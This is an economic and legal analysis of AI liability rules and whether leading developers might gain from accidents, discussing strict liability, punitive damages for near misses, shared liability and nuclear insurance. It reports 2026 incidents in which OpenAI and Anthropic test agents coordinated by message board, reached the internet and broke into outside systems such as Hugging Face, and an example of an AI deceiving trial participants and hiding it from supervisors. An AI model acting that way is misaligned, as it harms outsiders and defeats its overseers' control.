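In early June, Anthropic had submitted a draft filing to sell shares to the public, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. It went ahead and filed in October, so the incidents did not make it abandon the plan. They may still have lowered the price investors would pay, but no public estimate appears to separate this effect from everything else that affected AI companies that autumn.

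If the incidents really did cost the developers little, even a small gain from new rules could offset much of the loss. Suppose an incident costs a developer $200 million but brings it an expected gain of $50 million, for a net loss of $150 million. In the model, such incidents are then a third more likely than they would be without the gain (200/150 = 1.33), as long as the developer still spends something on preventing them. The third premise is therefore easier to satisfy for a break-in that harms outsiders than for a disaster like the 737 MAX crashes. But it still requires a gain, and the two proposals would do little to help the leaders by holding back rivals.

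Earlier in 2026 the White House used export control law to order Anthropic to cut off foreign users of its Mythos and Fable 5 models. The American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* reports that Anthropic withdrew the models from all users to be sure of complying. This was the opposite of an entrenchment gain, because the order restricted one leading company and not its competitors.

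The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency orders the only way for the federal government to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If a ban would cost a leading developer $500 million, and the law cut the yearly chance of an unexpected ban from 20% to 5%, the law would be worth $75 million a year to that developer before compliance costs. Rivals would have the same protection, so this is not an entrenchment gain. But if an accident made the law more likely, the law's value to the company at fault would reduce its net stake, just as an entrenchment gain would.

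### Who sees regulatory capture, and where

When Anthropic published its framework in June, The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* described it as an attempt to set the terms of the debate while Anthropic prepared to sell shares. Merchant and Noah, whose criticisms appear in the first section, don't think AI companies should design the rules that govern them.

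The sharpest criticism of the October draft came from people who want strict rules. Hashim thinks Anthropic's business interests outweighed its concern for safety. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, whom Hashim quotes, expects unlicensed auditors to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits available". Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety, said the draft made him "viscerally angry" and would probably make it harder for a court to stop a dangerous model than it is today. Hashim also objects that the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model. But he thinks the draft is better than the FRONTIER Act on company security and on what to do when a developer fails to contain a model.

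These critics accuse Anthropic of weakening the rules, while the argument about entrenchment concerns rules that shut out rivals. Weaker rules would shut out fewer rivals, because small developers could afford cheap, undemanding audits and the government could hardly ever block their models.

A weak federal law could still reduce what an accident costs the leader. Suppose an accident creates a 50% chance that states will pass strict laws costing the leader $2 billion. A federal law that blocked those state laws would spare the leader an expected loss of $1 billion. The leader would not profit from the accident, but it would have less reason to prevent one than if states were free to act.

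Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, answered the critics in a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He says that policymakers had asked what the June framework would look like as a bill, that the draft does not include everything Anthropic wants, and that its harm thresholds come from California law. He also says the company wants courts to be able to stop a dangerous model quickly, with protection against abuse of that power, and believes that Congress should override state safety laws only if it sets a very strong federal standard. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Cimino promised to revise the language on state law.

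Mowshowitz finds this inadequate because some mistakes with frontier AI might be impossible to undo. He thinks the government should be able to stop a model first and argue about it in court afterwards. He takes the danger of abuse seriously but believes Anthropic has put its business first.

Anthropic's earlier statements give some support to both sides. In June, its *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for giving the government power to block dangerous models and for safeguards against misuse of that power. The October draft contains both, but the safeguards are much stronger than Anthropic's critics expected.

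By Carpenter and Moss's definition, none of this is yet evidence of capture, because they require proof that policy has moved away from the public interest, and Congress has not adopted the draft. Anthropic may also have had enough influence to delay a bill. In autumn 2026 Newsquawk, a news service for investors, relayed a report from unnamed sources that three senators had been close to proposing a bill on advanced AI, but that disagreements with Anthropic had put it on hold. It is unclear whether the company wanted that bill to be stronger or weaker.

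Some of Anthropic's proposals would slow Anthropic too. In September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that asks for limits on how fast frontier developers, including his own company, advance. Cimino says the essay's ideas were too new to put into the draft bill. In a second part of the essay, at the end of November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how reliably a model does what its developers intend). He said no incident had prompted the delay.

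A delay like this is care in the sense used here, and a company that expected to profit from an accident would have little reason to delay. But the delay may not have reduced the danger much. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days. The delay could also serve Anthropic's interests if the government then required the same care of everyone, as in Denicolò's model.

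### Did either company take less care because it expected to gain?

There is plenty of evidence that OpenAI and Anthropic took too little care, but no public evidence that either did so because it expected an accident to bring favourable rules. Simpler explanations fit the evidence better.

In late May, a team at OpenAI noticed agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about suspicious activity, but the staff on duty decided they didn't need to stop the test, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI says the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know about the agents' message board. They fixed the immediate problem and let the tests resume, and the attack on Hugging Face began within a week.

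Anthropic admits that it could have checked before the tests whether the models could reach the internet, and monitored the records while the tests ran. It learned of the incidents, some of them three months old, only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look.

These precautions were cheap, so the companies probably didn't leave them out to gain from entrenchment. Suppose a check costs $1 million and lowers the chance of an incident by five percentage points. The check is worth paying for if the company expects an incident to cost it more than $20 million. If an incident would cost $200 million, a well-informed company would skip the check only if it expected the gain from new rules to offset at least 90% of that loss. It is much more likely that both companies underestimated what their agents could do. Boeing made the same kind of mistake about its pilots, although it had far more to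 lose.

Staff who decide at night whether to stop a test are also unlikely to be thinking about what Congress might do. Expectations about regulation, if they had any influence at all, would have had it earlier, when executives decided how many people should monitor tests and how much delay to accept. By then both companies were following the federal debate closely enough to write their own proposals, so they could have foreseen some of the effects of new rules. That satisfies part of the fourth premise, but it doesn't show that anyone connected those effects with the safety budget.

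Anthropic's decision to disclose its incidents is also hard to interpret. The two victims it had reached by 30 July had not noticed the break-ins, so it might have been able to keep the incidents secret. Accidents can lead to new rules only if legislators hear about them, so a company that wanted such rules would have a reason to disclose. So would a company that wanted to warn others or expected the story to come out anyway.

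Outsiders know little about the decisions that matter most. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examined the OpenAI incident independently, but OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes the warnings in May and June. The Federal Trade Commission's subpoenas reportedly cover documents on safety incidents and safeguards. If executives considered the prospect of favourable rules when they set safety budgets, those documents are one of the few places where evidence of it might appear.

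## Liability that offsets the gain

A court could keep a company from profiting from an accident by making the company at fault pay for the harm and for whatever it gained from the rules that followed. The court wouldn't need to know what the company's executives had expected from Congress. In practice, though, courts would find the gain very hard to measure.

### The corrected amount

Under strict liability, damages equal to the harm, H, give Shavell's firm the right incentive only if it loses nothing else. In the model, the firm also loses R in reputation and expects to gain qG from new rules. If D stands for damages, it minimises

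x + p(x)(D + R − qG)

This matches society's sum, x + p(x)H, when the part in brackets equals H, which gives

D = H − R + qG

So the firm should pay for the harm, minus the profit it loses when customers leave, plus its expected entrenchment gain. In the main example (in $ million),

D = 10,000 − 1,000 + 3,000 = 12,000

The net stake is then 12,000 + 1,000 − 3,000 = 10,000, which equals the harm. The table compares this with other amounts. The cost to society is spending on care plus expected harm.

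| Damages ($ million) | Net stake ($ million) | Chance of an accident | Cost to society ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 (the original example) | 2,000 | 5% | 639 |
| 10,000 (all the harm) | 8,000 | 1.25% | 402 |
| 12,000 (the corrected amount) | 10,000 | 1% | 400 |
| 17,000 (too much) | 15,000 | 0.7% | 407 |

In this example, nearly all the improvement comes from making the firm pay victims for all the harm. Adding the last $2 billion, to correct for the entrenchment gain, saves society less than $3 million.

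The correction matters more when the gain is large compared with the harm. In the first section's example, if the developer had known that the licensing law would follow, the right liability would have been 2 − 1 + 4 = $5 billion, two and a half times the harm.

q is only the increase in probability that the accident causes. If an accident raised the chance of rules only from 40% to 60%, q would be 20%, and the expected gain of $1 billion would cancel the lost reputation. The right amount of liability would then be $10 billion, which is ordinary compensation.

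### Measuring the gain in court

A court can't observe q, but it may not need to if it waits until the legislature has decided. It can then charge the firm the full gain if the rules pass and nothing extra if they don't. In the main example, the firm would pay $14 billion if the rules passed and $9 billion if they failed. With a 60% chance of rules, it would expect to pay the correct $12 billion. But the court would still have to decide whether the accident caused the rules. If they had a 40% chance of passing without the accident, this method would add $3 billion to the firm's expected bill instead of the correct $1 billion.

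Estimating G is harder, because it means predicting a company's profits for years under a new law. Share prices could help. In the example, the firm's value should rise by $2 billion when the rules pass. A court that knew investors had seen a 60% chance of the rules passing would divide this by the remaining 40% to get $5 billion. If it wrongly thought they had seen a 50% chance, it would get $4 billion. And if investors expected the court to take the gain away, the shares wouldn't rise. Rivals' shares might still fall, but their losses could overstate G, because rivals can lose much more than the leader gains.

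A court could also estimate the leader's gain from the rivals that closed. If they had revenue of $2 billion a year, and the leader picked up half of it and kept 15% as profit, it would gain $150 million a year, or $1.5 billion over ten years. This estimate leaves out any gain from higher prices, which could be far larger. It also assumes the rules caused every closure, although some rivals may have closed because their products were worse, in which case the leader would be paying for having a better product.

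Disgorgement, an order to hand over profits made through wrongdoing, would let a court look at profits the company has actually earned. But an entrenchment gain comes from a valid law that the company obeys, and a court would probably consider it too remote from the original carelessness. No American court appears to have raised damages because a later law helped the defendant.

A legislature could avoid these measurements by adding a fixed surcharge to damages, such as 20%. In the model, setting the surcharge too high does less harm than setting it too low. A net stake $5 billion too large costs society $7 million, compared with $31 million for one $5 billion too small. But the model assumes that the firm releases its product whatever the damages, and very high damages could lead it to abandon a useful one.

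Delay weakens any award. As van der Merwe and colleagues note, years or even decades can pass between filing a claim and the final judgment. To a firm that discounts future money by 10% a year, $12 billion payable in seven years is worth $6.2 billion today. Unless the court added interest, the firm's net stake would be $4.2 billion and its accident chance 2.4%.

A firm worth $8 billion can't pay $12 billion in damages. Its owners can lose at most $8 billion, so its chance of an accident would be 1.25%. For a firm worth $3 billion, the chance would be 3.3%, and no surcharge could lower it. But the owners wouldn't keep the entrenchment gain. If the rules passed before the court ruled, the $8 billion firm would lose $1 billion in reputation, gain $5 billion from weaker competition and be worth $12 billion, all of which would go towards the damages. If the rules failed, it would be worth $7 billion,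 so the victims would not recover all of their $10 billion. The next section covers insurance and whether other firms should pay the rest.

### Strict liability and negligence

Courts can be much less exact about damages under a negligence rule than under strict liability. In the model, the expected gain from entrenchment made the firm stop meeting a standard of $300 million of care. Raising damages from $4 billion to just over $5 billion would make it comply again, while strict liability would require damages of $12 billion to get the same care. Negligence requires less because a firm that meets the standard owes no damages.

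The weakness of negligence is that a firm that meets the standard pays no damages when it has an accident. It loses $1 billion in reputation but expects to gain $3 billion from the rules, so on average it comes out $2 billion ahead. It therefore has no financial reason to take any precaution that a court won't check. A court can check whether a developer ran a standard safety test, but it can hardly check whether the engineers thought carefully about what the test might miss.

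In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, the law professor Gabriel Weil (2024) also prefers strict liability. He argues that negligence only pushes developers to adopt well-established safety practices. For the most capable AI systems, nobody yet knows which practices would be enough, and only strict liability rewards a developer for finding better ones. In response to the objection that strict liability would hold back innovation, he says that governments can subsidise useful AI directly, without letting developers impose risks on other people.

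Shavell points out that strict liability and negligence also differ in how they affect a firm's decision to carry on a risky activity at all. Suppose a developer would collect all $350 million in benefits from releasing a model. The release requires $300 million of care and still causes $100 million of expected harm, so society would be better off without it. Under strict liability with corrected damages, the developer bears the full $400 million and doesn't release the model. Under negligence, a developer that takes the required care doesn't pay for the harm. Its net cost is $280 million, which is the cost of care minus its expected gain from an accident, so it releases the model.

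Negligence is also harder for victims to prove. According to *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil's summary of his longer paper, victims have to identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury, and not building the system doesn't count. Sometimes the accident itself is enough evidence of negligence. The law professor Anat Lior, quoted in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), gives the example of a self-driving car that runs a red light.

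Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that a company's failure to follow industry custom is strong evidence of negligence. But when an industry has only a few companies, the leader's practice can become the custom. Suppose the leader spends $139 million on care, its rivals copy it, and a court accepts that amount as reasonable. The leader then owes nothing for accidents that happen 5% of the time, even though the right standard was $300 million of care. Courts don't have to accept custom as reasonable, however. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for cargo lost in a storm because their tugs had no working radios, even though radios were not yet standard equipment.

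A very careful leader could raise its rivals' costs in the same way. If it developed a $300 million testing programme and courts began to expect one from every developer, a small developer would have to match it or risk losing every lawsuit. This would burden rivals much like the licensing law in the first section's example, without new legislation. But the leader would have earned its advantage by taking more care, as in Denicolò's model, and the public might be safer.

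### Weil's proposal for near misses

Damages cannot deter a disaster large enough to bankrupt the developer or leave no working courts. Weil calls such risks uninsurable. He proposes that courts charge developers for them earlier, through punitive damages on top of compensation, when a smaller accident shows that a much worse one could have happened.

In his example, a company puts an AI system in charge of a clinical trial for a risky drug. The system can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. One hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The court also finds that using this system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected harm from that risk is

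0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion

Each participant would therefore receive $20 million in punitive damages as well as the $100,000. Developers who expected such awards would have to take the risk of catastrophe into account, although they could never pay for the catastrophe itself.

The calculation is exact only if the smaller accident was certain to happen and reach a court. If the chance of that was one in four, the developer would have expected to pay only $500 million for a $2 billion risk, so the award would have to be $8 billion. The rarer near misses are, the larger the award has to be, until no company could pay it. Weil accepts that his proposal works badly if developers think near misses are unlikely.

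A reader of his summary worried that it would discourage only small incidents. Weil agrees that companies might learn to prevent near misses without doing much to prevent a catastrophe. He would therefore base punitive damages on how much the precautions against the smaller harm would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. If better checks on trial recruitment would not help prevent an AI catastrophe, the developer would owe little or nothing in punitive damages for neglecting them.

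American courts award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct and are reluctant to let them greatly exceed compensation. In Weil's example, punitive damages are 200 times compensation. He also knows of no precedent for basing them on harm that never happened, so he thinks the change is more likely to come from legislation than from court decisions. Van der Merwe and colleagues think regulation should deal with risks of this size, because a company can't pay more than it has.

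A jury would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. If the true chance in the example were 0.02%, the award would be ten times too high. Weil replies that a regulator deciding how strict to be must make the same estimate, and that a jury at least knows how the system failed.

The accidents Weil wants to penalise are also the ones most likely to entrench the leader, but his punitive damages don't replace the correction for the entrenchment gain. Suppose the accident in the main example also revealed $2 billion of uninsurable risk, and the same precautions would have prevented both. The net stake should then be $12 billion, which requires damages of $14 billion.

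Large penalties for near misses would also give companies a reason to hide them. Anthropic found its break-ins by searching its own test records, and it might not have searched if each discovery could have cost it billions.

### When approval protects a company from lawsuits

Courts normally treat obeying safety regulations as necessary but not sufficient to avoid liability, according to van der Merwe and colleagues. A legislature can instead make compliance a full defence. The case for this is that a regulator's experts have already weighed a product's benefits against its risks, while a jury sees only the person the product injured. It also lets companies know in advance what they have to do. The case against is that rules go out of date, and that the company often knows about dangers that the regulator doesn't.

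If the rules that follow an accident include this defence, the leader can gain protection from lawsuits as well as entrenchment. Suppose it expects to release ten more models, each with a 2% chance of an accident that would cost it $4 billion in damages. The protection would then be worth 10 × 0.02 × $4 billion = $800 million. In the main example, this would raise the value of the rules to the leader from $5 billion to $5.8 billion and the accident chance from 5% to 6.6%. The corrected damages would be about $12.5 billion. Rivals with approved models would have the same protection, so only part of its value is an entrenchment gain, but the full $800 million reduces the leader's net stake.

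The defence also weakens the leader's incentive to take care after the rules pass. If an approved model caused an accident, the leader would lose only $1 billion, from damage to its reputation, so without a requirement to do more it would accept a 10% chance of an accident. The regulator would have to make it spend $230 million on care to lower that chance to 2%, the level the leader would choose on its own if it faced $4 billion of liability.

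American law on medical products has produced both outcomes. In the early 1970s the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device, caused serious infections and several deaths. Congress responded in 1976 with a law that required approval before the riskiest new medical devices could be sold. The law also barred states from imposing safety requirements that differ from the federal ones or add to them.

In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court ruled that this clause covers lawsuits too. A balloon catheter had burst in Charles Riegel's artery during a heart procedure after his doctor inflated it beyond its rated pressure. The court held, eight to one, that a state-law jury verdict against the manufacturer would amount to an extra requirement for a device the FDA had approved. Patients can still sue if the manufacturer broke the federal rules.

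This protection favours companies that can afford the full approval process. Most new devices reach the market by a faster, cheaper route because they resemble an existing device, and the court had decided in 1996 that this route doesn't block such lawsuits. But A.H. Robins, whose Dalkon Shield had prompted the law, gained nothing from it. The company faced thousands of claims and went bankrupt in 1985.

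In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), by contrast, the Supreme Court held that FDA approval of a drug's warning label did not shield the manufacturer from liability under state law. Diana Levine, a musician, lost her forearm to gangrene after a clinic injected an anti-nausea drug in a way that let it reach an artery. A Vermont jury found the drug's warning inadequate, and the Court upheld the verdict by six votes to three. Congress had never barred such lawsuits over prescription drugs, and the 1962 law that followed thalidomide preserved state law except where it directly conflicted with the new federal rules. There was no such conflict in Levine's case because the manufacturer could have strengthened its warning without waiting for the FDA's permission.

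Thalidomide and the Dalkon Shield both led to stricter federal rules, but only the law that followed the Dalkon Shield protected approved products from lawsuits, through a single clause. A leading AI developer could put a similar clause in a bill it drafts, and legislators rushing to respond to an accident might not notice how much the clause was worth to the developer.

### The law in December 2026

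A new product liability directive begins to apply in the European Union on 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, so a victim has to prove that the software was defective and caused the damage, but not that the developer was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect if the victim shows that one is likely and technical complexity makes it too difficult to prove. Obeying safety rules is a defence only if the rules themselves caused the defect, so new rules would not give the leader the kind of protection that Medtronic had.

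The directive covers only individuals, and it excludes damage to property used solely for work, so the businesses whose accounts the AI model corrupted in the first section's example could not use it, and neither could a company like Hugging Face. Developers can also escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence could be important for AI models, whose behaviour often surprises their own developers, though member states may remove it.

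The United States has no federal law on liability for AI accidents. Negligence remains the default, and the law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability if they consider AI socially useful. What counts as reasonable care in AI is still unsettled.

Criminal law is hard to apply to the 2026 incidents because prosecutors have to show that someone intended the unauthorised access. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the law professor Paul Ohm, who told the Senate that the reports on OpenAI would read like a criminal indictment if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee" throughout. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer Johnson interviewed, thinks only the first company to have such an incident can plausibly say it didn't know what its agents could do.

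Liu reports that Senator Josh Hawley told the same hearing that "if you break it, you pay for it". Taken literally, this means strict liability with damages equal to the harm. In the main example, that rule would reduce the chance of an accident from 5% to 1.25% without any correction for the entrenchment gain.

The bill that Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy announced soon afterwards, the AI Agent Accountability Act, is narrower. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, says that a developer would be liable for hacking by its agents if it lacked reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that they could hack. That standard is much closer to negligence. Ohm wants Congress to impose strict liability when agents cause death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) notes that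 Hawley's support for new AI rules puts him at odds with much of his party and with the White House.

Hawley has also come close to making the entrenchment argument. In a post quoted in *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy* (Marcus 2026), he complained that AI chief executives were warning about their own products and wanted an antitrust exemption "as a reward". Such an exemption would let competing developers coordinate, which might help them agree to slow down. But if accidents made the exemption more likely, and the exemption raised the leader's profits, it would reduce the leader's net stake. Marcus agrees with Hawley about liability but objects to people who use liability as an argument against regulation.

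Two other proposals would make it easier to sue AI developers. The AI LEAD Act, from Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin, would classify AI systems as products and let victims sue developers in federal court, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*. States could still give victims stronger protection, as Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would help third parties sue AI developers, according to Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026).

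Other proposals would give developers a safe harbour, which protects them from some lawsuits if they meet certain conditions. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in 2025, would protect developers when professionals such as doctors and lawyers make mistakes using their AI, provided the developers publish technical information about their models. Most small developers could afford to do that, so the bill would probably do little to entrench the leader, but it would reduce what an accident costs any developer that qualifies. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposes protecting developers certified by a private body from liability for harm caused by customers who misuse their models. If certification were expensive, mainly large developers would get the protection.

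Several lawsuits against OpenAI will test the existing law. Florida sued in June over ChatGPT, claiming negligence and strict liability, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). In September a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued over the Hugging Face break-in under California's computer crime law. Its complaint relies on a state law, in force since January, that prevents defendants from avoiding responsibility by arguing that their AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit", according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

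California sued OpenAI on 16 November, according to *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026). The state accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance by testing its models without adequate safeguards, and of misleading people about its testing. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during tests. California wants disgorgement, $2,500 for each violation and a court order to stop the harm.

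The penalty would depend on how the court counts violations. If it counted 80 incidents, OpenAI would owe $200,000, which is trivial for a company of its size. If it counted one violation for each of a million people OpenAI had misled, the penalty would be $2.5 billion. Disgorgement could add to this, but it would probably cover only profits connected with the conduct in the complaint, not any future gain from federal rules.

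OpenAI objects that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI company faces. The objection has some merit, since Anthropic's agents also broke into other organisations' systems. But a penalty that only the company at fault pays gives it no advantage over its rivals, whereas a new rule for the whole industry might. If states sued every developer whose agents did this kind of damage, each would have a reason to prevent it.

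## Shared liability and compulsory insurance

If an accident does $10 billion of harm and the firm at fault can pay only $4 billion, the victims lose the other $6 billion. Lawmakers could make other developers pay the rest or require every developer to carry insurance. Either policy would get more money to victims, but neither reliably makes the leading firm more careful. Badly designed shared liability could reward the leading firm for its own accident.

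### Friedman's proposal

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that all the other frontier developers cover the damages that the firm at fault can't pay. The idea comes from state guaranty associations, through which American insurance companies pay the claims of an insurer that has failed. Each developer's share would depend on its level of risk, which a formula might estimate from its computing power, model size and AI revenue.

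Friedman wants to change what developers do before an accident. A company that may have to pay for a competitor's disaster has a reason to watch that competitor. Developers might agree on safety practices and outside audits, if competition law allows it, and share tools for detecting dangerous behaviour in AI models. They might also set up a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, as many of the largest American law firms have done. It could offer extra cover to members that take extra precautions.

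Friedman acknowledges that his scheme depends on courts holding developers liable. It wouldn't have applied to the break-ins of July 2026, because OpenAI and Anthropic could almost certainly have paid for the damage themselves.

One objection to shared liability is moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when somebody else bears part of the cost. Friedman's main answer is that the other developers should pay only after the firm at fault has run out of money. He also points out that moral hazard already exists when a company can't pay the damages it owes, and its victims bear the cost. Under his scheme competitors would bear it instead, and they are better able than victims to demand precautions beforehand.

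This answer holds in the model. The leader pays $4 billion for its own accident with or without the scheme, so its chance of an accident stays at 5%. But the scheme doesn't make the leader more careful unless its rivals find a way to pressure it.

Friedman expects the formula to help, because safer developers would owe less. But computing power, model size and revenue measure how big a developer is, and two more months of testing wouldn't change any of them. Even a formula that measured care might offer only a small reward. Suppose better testing cut the leader's share from 60% to 50%. This would save it $600 million if a rival had the accident, but with a 2% chance of that, the expected saving would be only $12 million. Lowering its own accident chance from 5% to 2% would cost the leader $92 million.

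### When a rival is at fault

Without shared liability, the leader in the model expects to gain $3 billion from the rules that follow a rival's accident. Under Friedman's scheme, a leader with a 60% share would owe 60% of $6 billion, or $3.6 billion. It would lose a net $600 million, so it would want its rivals to be safe. Giving away a test that cut a rival's accident chance from 2% to 1% would save the leader an expected $6 million, whereas without shared liability it would cost the leader $30 million in expected gain.

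This result depends on the leader's share and on the size of the unpaid damages. With a 40% share, the leader would owe $2.4 billion and still come out $600 million ahead. With a 60% share, it would come out ahead whenever the unpaid damages were less than $5 billion. If the rival could pay in full, the leader would owe nothing. The formula can also work against its purpose, because a leader that earned a lower share by becoming safer would have less reason to care about its rivals' safety.

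The other developers pay the remaining $2.4 billion. If this bankrupted one of them, and losing that competitor were worth more than $600 million to the leader, the leader would again gain from the accident.

Shared liability also gives the leader a reason to keep a rival's damages low. The leader could do this by helping the rival become safer, but also by helping it fight victims in court, or by keeping quiet about faults noticed while monitoring the rival.

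### When the leader is at fault

If the leader causes the accident, its rivals owe the $6 billion. In the first section's example, the leader had revenue of $40 billion and its two rivals had $1 billion each. If the formula divided that sum by revenue, each rival would owe $3 billion, or three years' revenue, and probably neither would survive. The leader's accident would then remove its competitors even if the legislature passed no new safety rules.

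The leader's owners benefit from weaker competition only if they keep the company. They lose it if the firm has to spend everything it has before anyone else pays, and the benefit then goes to whoever takes it over. But Friedman doubts that it is always wise to make the firm exhaust its assets first, because it might be close to a safety breakthrough, or its staff and technology might end up with a less scrupulous company. He therefore considers exceptions, as well as other triggers for shared payment, such as a fixed sum. A government would probably be most reluctant to let the leading firm fail, so the leader would also be the most likely to get an exception.

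Suppose the leader pays its $4 billion, stays in business, and gains $1 billion from its rivals' collapse. Its net stake falls from $2 billion to $1 billion, and its chance of an accident doubles from 5% to 10%.

One of Friedman's remedies is to treat the rivals' payments as loans that the firm at fault must repay. If the leader repaid the full $6 billion with interest, its liability would be $10 billion. Its net stake would be $7 billion, even if its rivals collapsed, and its accident chance would be 1.4%. A loan also improves on ordinary damages because the leader repays it out of future profits, including whatever it earns from weaker competition, so no court has to work out how large the entrenchment gain was.

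If the leader repaid the loan at $600 million a year for ten years without interest, and it discounts future money by 10% a year, the loan would cost it only about $3.7 billion in today's money, and its accident chance would be 2.1%. A rival that has to find $3 billion this year may also fail before the first repayment arrives. The government could advance the money to victims and collect it from the leader later, or limit how much each rival has to pay in a year.

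Rivals could also pay the leader to take more care. Together they face a 5% chance of owing $6 billion, an expected bill of $300 million. If the leader cut its accident chance to 2%, that bill would fall to $120 million. The extra care would leave the leader only about $32 million worse off, so its rivals could compensate it and still save nearly $150 million. But they would be paying the leader to reduce a risk it imposes on them, and they would need a way to check that it had taken the extra care.

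### What nuclear operators owe each other

American nuclear operators already have a form of shared liability. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the owner of a power plant must buy private insurance against harm to the public, currently $500 million for each site. If an accident does more damage than that, the owners of all large reactors in the country share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), the 95 reactors in the scheme bring the total available to $15.5 billion, or $16.3 billion with a 5% surcharge. An owner pays at most $24.7 million per reactor in one year, so paying the full amount would take more than six years.

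Beyond that limit the industry owes nothing, and Congress decides whether to provide more. The Fukushima disaster did more than $90 billion of damage to the public, according to media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service. Critics call the limit a subsidy. Supporters reply that victims get their money faster and more reliably than through ordinary lawsuits, partly because owners must give up most of their legal defences after a severe release of radiation.

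Nobody has ever had to make the later payments. The costliest accident so far was Three Mile Island, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* reports that insurers paid about $71 million in total for it, including litigation. They had $140 million of cover available at the time.

Equal shares give companies little reason to take care. If an accident did $10 billion of harm, insurance would pay the first $500 million and the owners would pay $100 million for each reactor. The company at fault would pay the same amount per reactor as everyone else, so if it had only one, it would pay 1% of the harm. Protecting the value of its own plant gives it a much stronger reason to be careful, as General Public Utilities learned after Three Mile Island.

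The scheme is also unlikely to strengthen the company at fault. It spreads the cost over 95 reactors and several years, so a single accident probably wouldn't bankrupt the other owners. When Congress added the shared payments in 1975, most utilities had a local monopoly, so one could not easily take another's customers. Frontier AI developers are few and compete for the same customers, so under a similar scheme each would owe a much larger share, and the leader would gain more if a rival failed.

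### Did the operators watch each other?

Trout notes that nuclear operators set up an effective body to monitor one another only after Three Mile Island, four years after shared liability began in 1975. Four years isn't long, and no operator had yet received a bill for another's accident, but it seems that the prospect of paying later was not enough to make them act, and that it took a real accident that damaged the whole industry's reputation.

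The body they created, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, inspects plants, gives their owners report cards and relies mainly on peer pressure. It once got a plant owner's two top executives dismissed by passing damaging information to the government regulator. The industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, accepts only members of the institute and uses its inspections to set premiums. Trout considers this unusually effective self-regulation, but he thinks it works partly because the government regulator can take away a plant's licence.

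Operators also had a reason to protect one another from scrutiny. After Three Mile Island, the plant's owner sued the reactor's manufacturer, and embarrassing facts about both companies began to come out. The companies abruptly settled under pressure from other plant owners, who wanted to avoid more bad publicity. AI developers that shared liability might put similar pressure on one another, and the public would learn less about what had gone wrong.

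### How premiums can price care

Insurance can make the entrenchment problem worse. Suppose an insurer covers the leader's $4 billion of damages for a fixed premium, without checking how careful the leader is. An accident would then cost the leader only $1 billion in reputation, while it would expect to gain $3 billion from new rules, so it would prefer to have the accident.

A premium that depends on care avoids this. If the insurer can see the leader's precautions, it can charge $200 million (5% of $4 billion) when the chance of an accident is 5%, and $80 million when it is 2%. Each precaution then saves the leader as much in premiums as it would have saved in expected damages without insurance. But this only restores the leader's original incentive. Its net stake is still $2 billion, and its chance of an accident is still 5%.

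Trout also argues that if insurers only charged fair premiums, companies in a race would face the same choices as before. He expects more from insurers' other work, such as paying for safety research, inspecting customers and refusing to insure those that don't follow a safety code. An insurer doesn't care which of its customers wins the race, so it can set a minimum standard that none of them would choose alone.

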